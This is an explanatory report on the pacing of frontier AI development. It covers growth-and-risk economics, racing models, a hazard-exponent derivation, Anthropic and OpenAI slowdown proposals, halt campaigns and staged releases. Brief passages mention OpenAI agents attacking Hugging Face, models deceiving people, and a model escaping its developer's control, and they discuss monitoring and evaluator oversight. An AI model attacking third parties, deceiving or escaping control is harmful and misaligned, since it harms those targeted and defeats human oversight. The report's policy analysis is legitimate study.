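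Frontier AI poses both a one-time risk and a continuing one. A new model may do something disastrous when its developer first runs it. If it doesn't, people can still misuse it for as long as it remains available.

### A model in which faster growth is safer

The best-known formal case for speed is *Existential Risk and Growth*, by the economist Philip Trammell and by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who now runs an investment fund focused on AI. The latest version (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is typically positive "and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer. The paper studies existential catastrophes, the worst part of catastrophic risk, which it defines as human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare.

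The mathematics is easiest to follow in an earlier version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, which begins with state risk alone. Let δ(A) be the hazard, the probability of catastrophe per year, at technology level A. Let s(A) be the speed at which society passes through that level. The total hazard over all levels is

X = ∫ δ(A) / s(A) dA

and the chance that no catastrophe ever happens is e^(−X). Speed appears only below the line, so passing through any level faster lowers the total. The exception is a world in which the total is infinite because the hazard never falls far enough. There a catastrophe comes sooner or later, and a temporary burst of speed cannot prevent it. Permanent stagnation at a dangerous level leads to the same end.

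Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason to expect the hazard to fall. As people grow richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they will give up more consumption for safety. In their model, a planner at first accepts each new technology without restriction, and the hazard rises. Later the planner spends enough on safety, or bans enough dangerous uses, to bring it down. Economists call a path that rises and then falls a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who proposed one for income inequality.

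In the model, long-term survival is possible only if doubling a person's consumption more than halves the value they get from an extra dollar. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a mid-range estimate from the economics literature, in which doubling consumption cuts that value by about 65%.

In their worked example, the hazard is 0.1% a year today and peaks in about 25 years, so the chance of surviving from now on is about 65%. Because a sudden ten-year leap in technology lets society skip ten risky years, it raises that chance, but only by about 0.7 percentage points. If the leap itself had just over a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, that risk would cancel the gain.

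Transition risk can make faster development more dangerous. Suppose the hazard also rises with speed, s, in proportion to s^ζ. Total risk then contains the factor s^(ζ−1), so the effect of speed depends on whether ζ is above or below 1. If ζ is 1, running two risky experiments at the same time is as dangerous as running them one after the other, and acceleration only changes when they happen. If ζ is above 1, running them at the same time is more dangerous, so acceleration raises the risk.

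The 2025 version keeps this condition. In a passage quoted in the business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that faster growth increases transition risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. The safest growth rate may then be finite, though it remains above zero as long as there is any state risk. The paper therefore refutes permanent stagnation, which few people in AI policy propose. 2PM treats it as a refutation of those who want to slow down, but the safest rate could be well below the rate at which AI is advancing now.

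### What the model assumes about policy

The planner in the model restricts a technology as soon as it becomes dangerous enough, without waiting for hearings, elections or court challenges. The response lag in the timing inequality is therefore zero.

This assumption makes faster development look much safer, but only once the planner has started to give up consumption for safety, which is about 25 years away in the worked example. Until then, a brief acceleration raises transition risk only if ζ exceeds 1. After that, the threshold is 1 + β/(γ − 1), where β measures how strongly the hazard responds to safety policy and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. In the worked example, β = 2 and γ = 1.5, so the threshold rises to 5, and a brief acceleration raises transition risk only if the hazard grows faster than the fifth power of speed.

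Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that this exaggerates the benefit, because it assumes that a single safety effort protects against many dangers at once. One system that monitors sewage for new diseases covers every laboratory in a city, but each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Testing frontier models is more like providing that equipment, because assessing two models at the same time takes roughly twice the staff. People with the right training are also scarce.

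They also consider the opposite extreme, where safety improves with calendar time regardless of technology. In their example, the hazard is the technology level multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks as 1/(1 + t)², where t is time. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the total hazard over all time is 2, and the chance of survival is about 14%. If technology grows as (1 + t)^1.5 with the same safety factor, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain. This example supports the argument that slow social responses make faster development more dangerous, even though it comes from a model built to defend acceleration.

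Real policy lies somewhere between the two. Carl Shulman, who has written widely on catastrophic risk, thinks the model starts much too far towards the optimistic end. He was criticising an early draft, Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, which already contained the Kuznets curve. In his view, treating safety policy as the choice of one decision-maker for the whole world ignores failures of collective action, which are a central part of the problem. For example, governments may refuse to limit their own AI developers unless others do the same.

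*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value of roughly $10 million that American policymakers place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. If the risk falls within the next 20 years, spending 5% of national output a year to remove it could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the scenarios Jones modelled, it was worth spending at least 1% of output a year, even with no weight on future generations.

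One per cent of American output is around $300 billion. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the whole world spent about $100 million in 2020 on work aimed specifically at existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider that figure far too low, because it omits the cost of regulation and of safety work done for other reasons. Even if the true figure were a hundred times higher, it would be one-thirtieth of the $300 billion that Jones's calculation supports for the United States alone.

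Competition between developers makes the gap worse. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose research raises the risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Past a certain point, each firm wants to stop only if its rival also stops. If each can immediately see what the other does, both eventually stop, though possibly later than a single firm would. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, neither may ever stop, which makes disaster certain. The same happens if each firm thinks it likely enough that its rival will never stop.

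The firms in this model count only their own losses, so the race could be too fast for everyone else even when it ends. The model is a simplified duopoly in which stopping is irreversible, whereas real companies can pause and resume. Still, two company heads have described the same predicament. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2026 that he thought he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach.

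Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept in the 2024 version that their result can fail if policy is poor enough. They write that a general slowdown lowers total risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefit of getting rich sooner. They also reject using their work to argue against regulation, because growth in their model makes people safer largely by leading to strict regulation sooner.

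### Adding slow preparation

A simple derivation shows what happens between the two extremes, when preparation advances steadily but more slowly than a perfect planner would want. The derivation is original to this report and does not come from the economic literature.

Let AI capability after t years be gt, so that g is the speed of development. Let social preparation be rt, where preparation means the laws, inspectors, treaties and habits that keep a given level of capability safe. Suppose the hazard per year depends on how far capability has outgrown preparation:

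hazard per year = c(gt / rt)^n = c(g / r)^n

Here c is a constant, and n measures how sharply the danger grows as preparation falls behind. Reaching capability level A takes A/g years. Multiplying the yearly hazard by the number of years gives the total risk, in the sense of cumulative hazard:

X = c(g / r)^n × A / g = cA·g^(n−1) / r^n

Doubling the speed of AI development halves the time it takes to reach A but makes each year more dangerous. Which effect is larger depends on n. The last column of the table assumes a total hazard of 0.2 before the speed-up, or an 18% chance of catastrophe.

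| n | Hazard per year | Total risk | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as high | Falls by 29% | 13% |
| 1 | Twice as high | Unchanged | 18% |
| 2 | Four times as high | Doubles | 33% |

If n is 0, preparation makes no difference and the formula describes a pure state risk, which speed always reduces. So people who agree on how long laws take may still disagree about acceleration, only because they disagree about n.

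Faster progress is safer at n = 0.5 only if the world is safe once AI reaches level A, for example because AI at that level can remove the danger. If the hazard instead remains, and capability stops at A while preparation continues, then at n = 1 or below preparation reduces the hazard so slowly that the remaining risk is infinite. At n = 2, the hazard falls quickly enough for the remaining risk to be finite. This remaining risk equals the risk already run on the way to A, so it also doubles when the speed of progress doubles.

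The formula is also too smooth, because a law adds a great deal of preparation all at once when it takes effect. Capability and preparation have no natural units, and changing the units can change n, so an estimate of n based on one measure of capability doesn't apply to another.

### What could reveal the exponent

Nobody has measured n for catastrophic AI risk, and nobody can measure it directly without catastrophes to count, but smaller incidents might provide an estimate. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, so the rates of serious incidents before and after that date could be compared. If preparation had kept its old pace, n = 2 would imply about 3.6 times as many serious incidents per year, and n = 0.5 about 1.4 times as many.

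A raw count of incidents would mislead, though, because companies ran far more agents in 2026 than in 2025, looked harder for misbehaviour and came under pressure to report it. Incidents per thousand hours of agent work, counted by the same rules before and after, would be much better evidence. Even then, haste might affect minor accidents and disasters differently.

Experiments could help answer part of the question. A company could plant faults in several models, give its testers different amounts of time, and record how many faults they miss. If halving the time more than doubles the number missed, haste is harmful at that stage.

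When institutions are already busy, n is plausibly above 1. Suppose an agency can assess ten AI models a month on average. Under the simplest assumptions about queues, if five models arrive each month, each takes about six days from arrival to finished assessment. If nine arrive each month, each takes about a month. An 80% increase in workload therefore makes the delay five times as long. The same increase would make little difference to an agency with plenty of idle staff, so n probably rises as spare capacity shrinks.

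But some dangers take time to develop. Criminals have to learn what a new model can do for them, and if a safer model replaces it before they do, they have less opportunity to use it. For dangers like that, n could be below 1, at least where the newer model is safer and the developer can withdraw the old one.

### AI as a defence

The derivation holds r fixed, and many advocates of speed would object to that assumption first. AI can find software flaws, monitor other AI systems, help design vaccines and advise officials, so faster AI development could also speed up preparation. If doubling g also doubles r, the total risk halves, whatever n is.

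At n = 2, doubling the speed of AI development leaves total risk unchanged if preparation becomes just 41% faster. The rough saving estimated for Ireland's deliberation on abortion would have made the whole process 1.3 times as fast. If preparation sped up by that much, doubling the speed of AI would raise risk by about 18%, whereas risk would double if preparation didn't speed up at all. Software defence could speed up more than Ireland's deliberation, though utilities would still have to install the repairs.

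The effect of faster development on catastrophic risk depends heavily on which abilities come first. A model that can find security flaws helps attackers as well as defenders, and an attacker needs only one flaw that nobody has repaired. Developers could work on protective tools before dangerous ones, an approach Bostrom called differential technological development. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that even several years of this approach could be quite valuable if transformative AI may come soon. Trammell and Aschenbrenner likewise accept that promoting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering diseases may do more good than speeding up or slowing down all research.

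AI might also reduce other dangers, and the larger those dangers are, the stronger this reason for haste. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change, one in 30 from engineered pandemics and one in ten from AI. Spread evenly over the century, the first three add up to about 0.35% per decade. On these figures, a ten-year delay that lowered the risk from AI from 10% to 9.6% would reduce total existential risk, even if advanced AI would have eliminated the other three dangers.

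These are one careful author's guesses, and the risk is probably not spread evenly over time, since Ord expected much of the pandemic risk to come from future technology. With the hazard of 0.1% a year in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, a ten-year delay would have to lower the risk from AI by a full percentage point to offset the other risk during those years. Disasters that kill many millions without ending civilisation are more likely than extinction, so delaying a tool that could prevent them adds more risk.

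### Early release and an earlier start

Another argument for speed is that people adapt to what they can see. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), Altman defended releasing successive models early, arguing that a gradual transition gives the public, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening and to put regulation in place. The EU's AI Act partly supports him. Member states were already discussing requirements for general-purpose AI in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, but legislators agreed on firm duties only after its release.

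In the timing model, early release brings the warning forward without changing when the danger arrives. A company could publish what its best system can do, or let outsiders use it under supervision, without training a successor any sooner, but in practice early release and faster development tend to go together. ChatGPT attracted money and competitors to the field as well as the attention of legislators, so the same release gave society an earlier warning and less time to act on it. Early release also doesn't help with models that a company uses only internally, as OpenAI was doing when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

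In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that progress may become very rapid once AI can do most AI research, and that its speed depends partly on how much unused computing power is available. If that stage starts earlier, while there is less hardware, it could last longer and peak at a more manageable speed. People would also have AI advice for longer before the hardest decisions. In his essay, Altman similarly favoured an early start and a slow takeoff, because less spare computing power would have built up.

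The derivation shows that this argument for starting early works only if n is above 1. Suppose developers can reach level A at the end of 2028 either by steady progress over two years or by a surge in the second year alone. If nobody prepares until rapid progress is visible, the surge amounts to doubling the speed, which doubles the risk at n = 2 but lowers it at n = 0.5. When n is above 1, however, a general speed-up is harmful. The argument therefore supports moving progress from later to now, but not adding progress at both times.

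If people would have prepared for the full two years anyway, the early start loses its advantage, because capability is higher throughout the first year for the same amount of preparation. Someone also has to ensure that progress is slower later. Early success attracts investment, which pays for more chips, so the peak may arrive sooner without being any lower. The added risk from speeding up comes immediately, but the benefit depends on companies and governments slowing down later, which they have not promised to do.

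### The interests of people alive today

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives another reason for speed. People are now dying of disease and old age, which AI far more capable than any human might cure. Bostrom compares developing such AI to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. For people now alive, ageing is in effect a state risk much larger than nuclear war.

His simplest calculation assumes that people alive today have about 40 more years on average. If superintelligent AI could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, they could expect about 1,400 more years. Someone who cared only about their life expectancy would then accept any risk of catastrophe below about 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 more years averages out to about 40 years.

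That is a choice between now and never, but if waiting makes AI safer, there is also the question of how long to wait. Bostrom's more elaborate models address this, allowing for safety research, discounting of the future and the diminishing value of extra years. Many of them recommend a short pause late in development, because researchers can learn most about safety once they have the actual system to study.

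The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how much a law must reduce risk to justify waiting for it. About 60 million people die each year, or some 0.75% of the world's population. If AI would have saved all of them, which is a generous assumption, then waiting two years for a law means that about 1.5% of people now alive die during the wait. Waiting is still in the interest of people now alive if the law cuts the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than about 1.5 percentage points. A serious testing regime might well do that, but a law that only required companies to publish documents might not.

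The calculation leaves out everyone not yet born, a choice Bostrom's paper makes deliberately. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects to this omission. Including future generations changes the answer drastically, because extinction would prevent all later lives, while a delay of a few years would hardly affect them. Bostrom himself made this point in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), calculating that, for a utilitarian, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

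Few people would count only those alive today, or weigh every possible future person equally. Most care about their own survival and their children's, and also about whether humanity continues. Giving even modest weight to later generations makes a wait of several years easy to justify, but only if people use the time in ways that reduce the risk.

### Learning before adoption becomes irreversible

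Economists have also studied what a society should do when it can learn more about a danger by waiting. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a technology that raises productivity in many sectors but may cause a disaster. If the disaster comes, some sectors that have adopted the technology cannot go back to the old one. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that the technology is safe.

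In their model, the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, slowly at first and then faster. If the potential damage is proportional to the productivity gains, a faster-growing technology should be adopted more slowly. A more powerful technology offers larger benefits but also larger potential losses, so it is worth learning more before committing to it. Private firms adopt the technology too quickly because they do not bear all the damage.

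Suppose, as an invented example, that a technology has a 50% chance of being dangerous, and that if it is, the hazard rate for a disaster is 20% a year. After five years without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 27%. The evidence is the five years without a disaster, so better software would not have produced it sooner.

Frontier AI weakens this kind of learning because the record of old models is a poor guide to new ones, which also makes frontier AI hard to insure. Faster development shortens each model's record as the stakes rise. The theory is about adoption, so it applies best to decisions such as letting AI run a power grid, where each sector can wait for evidence from the others. It applies less well to a model that escapes its developer's control, which can do damage before any sector has decided whether to adopt it.

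To address that danger, someone has to limit development itself. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has since joined Anthropic, argues for this in *Paths and Waystations in AI Safety* (2025). He names three things a society needs to develop AI safely: progress on safety, the ability to evaluate risks, and the ability to hold back when the risks are too high, which he calls capability restraint. Restraint matters because the other two can fall short. If a test shows that the next model would be dangerous and nobody yet knows how to make it safe, the test helps only if the developer can stop.

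Carlsmith sees restraint as a way to make better use of AI for safety. In a companion essay, *AI for AI Safety*, he describes a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to speed up safety work greatly but not yet able to overpower human control. Competition may push developers through that range in months. If they could hold back there, people would have more time to use those systems for evaluation, security and institutional design. This is close to Bostrom's short pause, although Bostrom bases his argument on the deaths that a longer pause would cause.

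Restraint carries risks that depend on who exercises it. If only the most careful companies hold back, less careful ones may take the lead. A government strong enough to stop every developer could also keep the most powerful systems for itself. Chips can also accumulate during a pause, which would make progress afterwards faster than if nobody had paused. A year of restraint could be worth these risks if examiners learn to test the new systems and legislators pass a law in that time. If neither happens, society ends the pause with more unused computing power and about as little protection as before.

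## Ways to match the response to the pace

A society can give its institutions more time by slowing AI development, or reduce the time they need by doing some of their work in advance. In the second half of 2026, several heads of AI companies publicly supported a slowdown, mostly on condition that their rivals slowed down too.

### The employees' letter

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without stopping development. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people could understand or control. No company or country wanted to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical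 and governance tools for slowing everyone down together.

thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* points out that the letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. This made it easier to sign. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes how much the signatories disagreed. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

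OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Altman said the same week that companies might have to slow down to give "enough time for society to harden" around new capabilities. The letter is not binding, and its main value would be an early start on ways to verify a slowdown. If governments began that work only after deciding they needed a slowdown, it would add to the response lag.

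### Amodei's two essays

Amodei went further in September and argued that companies should slow down now. His plan has three steps, each harder to enforce than the one before:

- Every frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, nearly the same access as its own employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, and they report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of these agreements would be legally difficult, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals, so governments would have to help.
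- Democratic governments seek similar limits with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

The first step is the only one a company can take without anyone else's consent. Anthropic committed to it immediately and OpenAI followed, but evaluators invited by a company can only report what they see, not stop a training run.

Amodei therefore asked for a law in his second essay, on 30 November. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out the law's five principles, which would apply only to frontier companies.

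| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does voluntarily |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A report when a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as at release | Publishes risk reports |
| Testing and audits | Tests by an agency or licensed outsiders; regulators could block release, training or internal use | Works with METR and with American and British government testers |
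| Embedded evaluators | Access close to an employee's, at every frontier company | Has let evaluators in |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build its successors | Is testing a 14-day wait |
| Pacing by capability | No training or deployment above set thresholds without matching safety | Has delayed its next model by at least six weeks |

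Amodei proposes no figures for the capability thresholds in the last row, leaving them to a qualified agency. States could pass stricter laws, and a company that obeyed the rules could still be sued for carelessness.

The speed limit addresses the cycle in which each model helps to build the next. Suppose capability doubles every four months, each doubling takes one new model, and all work towards the next model stops during a 60-day wait. The wait would increase the doubling time to six months. The six doublings in the timing model would then take 36 months instead of 24, which is just long enough for the 36-month law.

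That is the most the rule could achieve under these assumptions, because a real company would keep working during the wait, using its staff and its previous model. The wait would matter more if AI became able to build a successor in two weeks, because a 60-day wait would then lengthen the time between models from two weeks to about two and a half months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would add less than three months to the 24-month window, even if every rival copied it and all work stopped during each wait.

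Anthropic also postponed the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued and that the company would wait longer if its safety and security work fell short. It had paused the general release of new frontier models as well, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei describes these measures as experiments, so Anthropic can end them at any time.

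### OpenAI's thresholds

A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before crossing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour (summarised in Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026).

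To measure capability, OpenAI suggests combining other tests with perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens, or word fragments, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one-eighth has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower score.

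Perplexity takes little computation to measure and changes smoothly, which suits a threshold. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can hardly compare their scores and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Thresholds based on training computation also miss these gains. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's published scores, because they come from its internal code. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits or what governments would do.

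### What the public could do with the time

Amodei wants an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, mainly to work on alignment, which means making AI systems behave as people intend. He adds that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that slower progress would leave more time for public deliberation. OpenAI also says that society should decide how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Edward Hughes, a scientist who commented on the employees' letter, gives a practical reason for waiting. He says the benefits of AI depend on understanding how large numbers of people use AI systems together, which takes time.

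The average citizens' assembly in the OECD's data took 47 weeks. An extra year would be enough for an assembly on frontier AI, but not for the law that should follow it. Two years would come close to the 26 months that Ireland needed for its assembly, referendum and statute on abortion. Somebody would have to convene the assembly early in the slowdown to make use of the extra time.

### Campaigns for a full halt

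Other campaigners want frontier development to stop altogether. Around the start of December 2026, a group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, with a budget of at least $1 million. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told the Associated Press that a pause would give Congress, which moves slowly, enough time to write good legislation. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence.

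A halt is simpler to draft than a capability threshold, since nobody has to judge which frontier models are dangerous. But Congress would still have to pass it, and Congress has not agreed on much milder rules. The nuclear precedent is also discouraging. American campaigners called for a freeze in 1980, and the House passed a non-binding resolution in favour in 1983, but the United States and the Soviet Union never adopted one. Still, some historians credit the movement with pushing President Reagan towards arms talks. A campaign for an AI halt could likewise make a weaker limit easier to pass, even if it failed to win a halt.

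Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes that companies can build it safely. The blogger thezvi complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei does not explain this last belief or say whether he would still object to a pause if every country took part.

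### Rules written in advance

Legislators can pass a law now that applies automatically once a model reaches a stated capability. For instance, it could require a developer to cut a model off from outside networks as soon as tests show that it can break into a typical company's systems unaided. The bargaining and the vote would then happen before the warning point, which would remove most of the legislative part of the lag.

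Laws written in advance are less accurate, because legislators have to describe a danger before they have seen it. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes how Anthropic's June 2026 proposal handles this problem. The proposal starts with figures that are easy to check. The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Officials would review these criteria at least once a year and eventually replace them with tests of what a model can do.

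Capability tests measure the danger more directly but are harder to get right. METR's time horizons, for example, could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is about 1.2 doublings, so at four months per doubling, a duty tied to a particular horizon could start about five months too early or too late. A company could also stop just below the threshold. AI companies already use their own capability levels, and Diario TI mentions that OpenAI has rated its model GPT-6.2 Astra "high" for self-improvement. A company that sets the level, runs the test and decides what follows can change any of the three.

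A second option is to give a regulator the power to set and revise the thresholds, which lets it skip the first five of the nine lawmaking steps. The EU's AI Act does this in part. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risks, and the Commission can change that figure without a new law. Parliament or the member states can block a change by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period to six. American agencies have less discretion because, since a Supreme Court decision in 2024, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Congress would therefore have to spell out the powers it meant to grant.

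Delegation gives up some democratic control, since voters cannot remove a regulator directly. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, makes this complaint in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), objecting that Amodei devotes pages to controlling AI and none to the officials who would have the power to shut it off. Legislators can limit the danger by making each order expire and giving the company a prompt hearing, as the FRONTIER Act would.

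Expiry dates can shorten the bargaining over a law, because opponents have to accept it for only a few years. A compulsory review also puts the subject back on the agenda even if there has been no scandal. *The closing window for AI governance*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, warns that the AI Act may lock Europe into rules that no longer fit, and asks for ways to evaluate and adapt policy quickly. A fixed review date is one of the simplest ways to do this.

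But a legislature may renew a law without much thought, as Congress did with most of the expiring parts of the Patriot Act. It may also fail to renew a good one. In July 2023 Congress let a programme lapse that had required chemical plants to guard against terrorists, and federal inspectors lost their authority to enforce it. An AI testing law could lapse the same way, just when models had become more dangerous.

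Governments can also keep an emergency bill ready without passing it. British officials had drafted a law for an influenza pandemic before COVID-19 appeared, and the government used it for the Coronavirus Act. Parliament passed the act in six days in March 2020, with a two-year expiry date and a vote every six months on whether to keep its temporary powers. This preparation removes most of the drafting time, but it does not guarantee that people will apply the law correctly. Prosecutors reviewed the first 44 cases that police had charged under the act and found every charge to be wrong, because the police had used powers meant for potentially infectious people on other people.

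An AI version might let a minister suspend a model for a few weeks and order data centres to stop running it. Legislators could debate its wording in public before a crisis. Like the other advance rules, it would still need trained staff. If a duty takes effect automatically but nobody can test the model, regulators have to wait, as Europe's did for the AI Act's late standards.

### Adaptation buffers and Claude Mythos Preview

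Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, doubts in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that governments can keep dangerous AI capabilities out of the wrong hands for good, and thinks that trying to do so would lead to more authoritarian controls. She would have society adapt during what she calls adaptation buffers. The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner* explains that a buffer begins when developers first demonstrate a capability, usually at high cost, and ends when the capability becomes widely available.

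The lag between open-weight and closed models gives a rough idea of how long a buffer lasts. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were, on average, about four months behind the best closed models. That is one doubling at the pace of 2026, and half the time the EU took to amend the AI Act. The average may not hold for every capability, and a rival could end the buffer sooner by releasing an equally capable closed model to the public.

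Slowing the leading companies could also shorten the buffer. If they reach a capability six weeks later while open-weight developers keep their current pace, the four-month buffer shrinks to about two and a half months. Attackers get the capability no sooner, but defenders have less time to use it first. A slowdown avoids this problem if it also covers open-weight developers, or if those developers progress mainly by copying the leaders.

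Anthropic deliberately used a buffer in April 2026. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that the company declined to release its model Claude Mythos Preview publicly because it was too good at finding flaws in software. Instead, Anthropic gave access to several dozen organisations that make or maintain important software, including Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair their products before attackers had a similar tool.

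Some repairs came quickly. Maintainers fixed a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a video tool built into many other programs. Two weeks after the announcement, Mozilla released a version of its Firefox browser that fixed 271 flaws the model had found. But the model found flaws faster than people could check and repair them. When Anthropic announced the model, it said that more than 99% of the flaws discovered so far were still unfixed.

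With an average lag, an open-weight model would have caught up by about August. Firefox normally updates itself, so most of its users would have had the repairs by then. But a typical utility that installs repairs only during its yearly shutdown would still have been exposed. Legislators could not have passed a law by then unless they had written it beforehand. Nobody can say how many attacks the restricted release prevented, because nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released the model to everyone.

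The company also chose the defenders by itself, and a small hospital not on the list had to rely on its software suppliers. Arms Control Today's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* observes that AI laboratories can now alter global security faster than states can design rules. This time a laboratory used that power with some care. A regulator with authority over staged releases could publicly set the order of access and require utilities to schedule extra shutdowns while the buffer lasted.

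### Wasted time and rivals who catch up

A slowdown helps only if people use the time. Amodei objects on these grounds to the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause. He thinks a pause made little sense then, because models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent. He says that studying them to learn about later dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but that today's models show researchers a great deal about how AI goes wrong.

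His argument is about technical research and applies less well to legislation. An extra six months in 2023 would have brought the EU's rules for general-purpose models closer to the models they were meant to govern. Legislators might also have written worse rules, since they knew less about the dangers.

Anthropic is using its current delay for technical and organisational work inside the company. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others. It has also restricted access to its most sensitive models and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. If Anthropic starts training in January as planned, the new Congress will have gained almost nothing from the delay.

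Biologists once made better use of a pause. In July 1974 a group of them asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California the following February to agree on precautions, and the US National Institutes of Health issued safety guidelines in June 1976. The pause covered named experiments, and everyone knew what work had to be done before those experiments resumed. The government could also easily enforce the guidelines because most of the researchers, unlike AI companies, depended on public grants.

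Competitors may use a pause to catch up. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Freedom Bunker notes that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's view that a meaningful slowdown would require several leading laboratories in several countries to agree.

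On these figures, a six-week delay would reduce the United States' lead over China by between an eighth and a quarter. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, which is at least as long as the whole lead, so American companies could not slow down that much on their own without losing their lead. Either China would have to slow down as well, or export controls would have to delay its developers by about as much. thezvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei says, and doubts that Chinese companies would push far beyond the frontier if they reached it. If he is right, American companies could slow down for longer, but few governments would want to rely on that guess.

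### Who sets the limits and who lifts them

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) objects that the companies would be policing themselves. He accepts that Amodei is probably sincere but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. His example is the embedded evaluators. Bank supervisors can do their job, he argues, because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose severe fines. He also argues that an evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the company's staff at the next desk will eventually apply for a job at the company. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001.

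In his second essay, Amodei writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution", and calls for compulsory evaluators, licensed testers and an agency that can stop training. Governments could also pay the evaluators from a levy on the companies, so that no single company controls their salaries.

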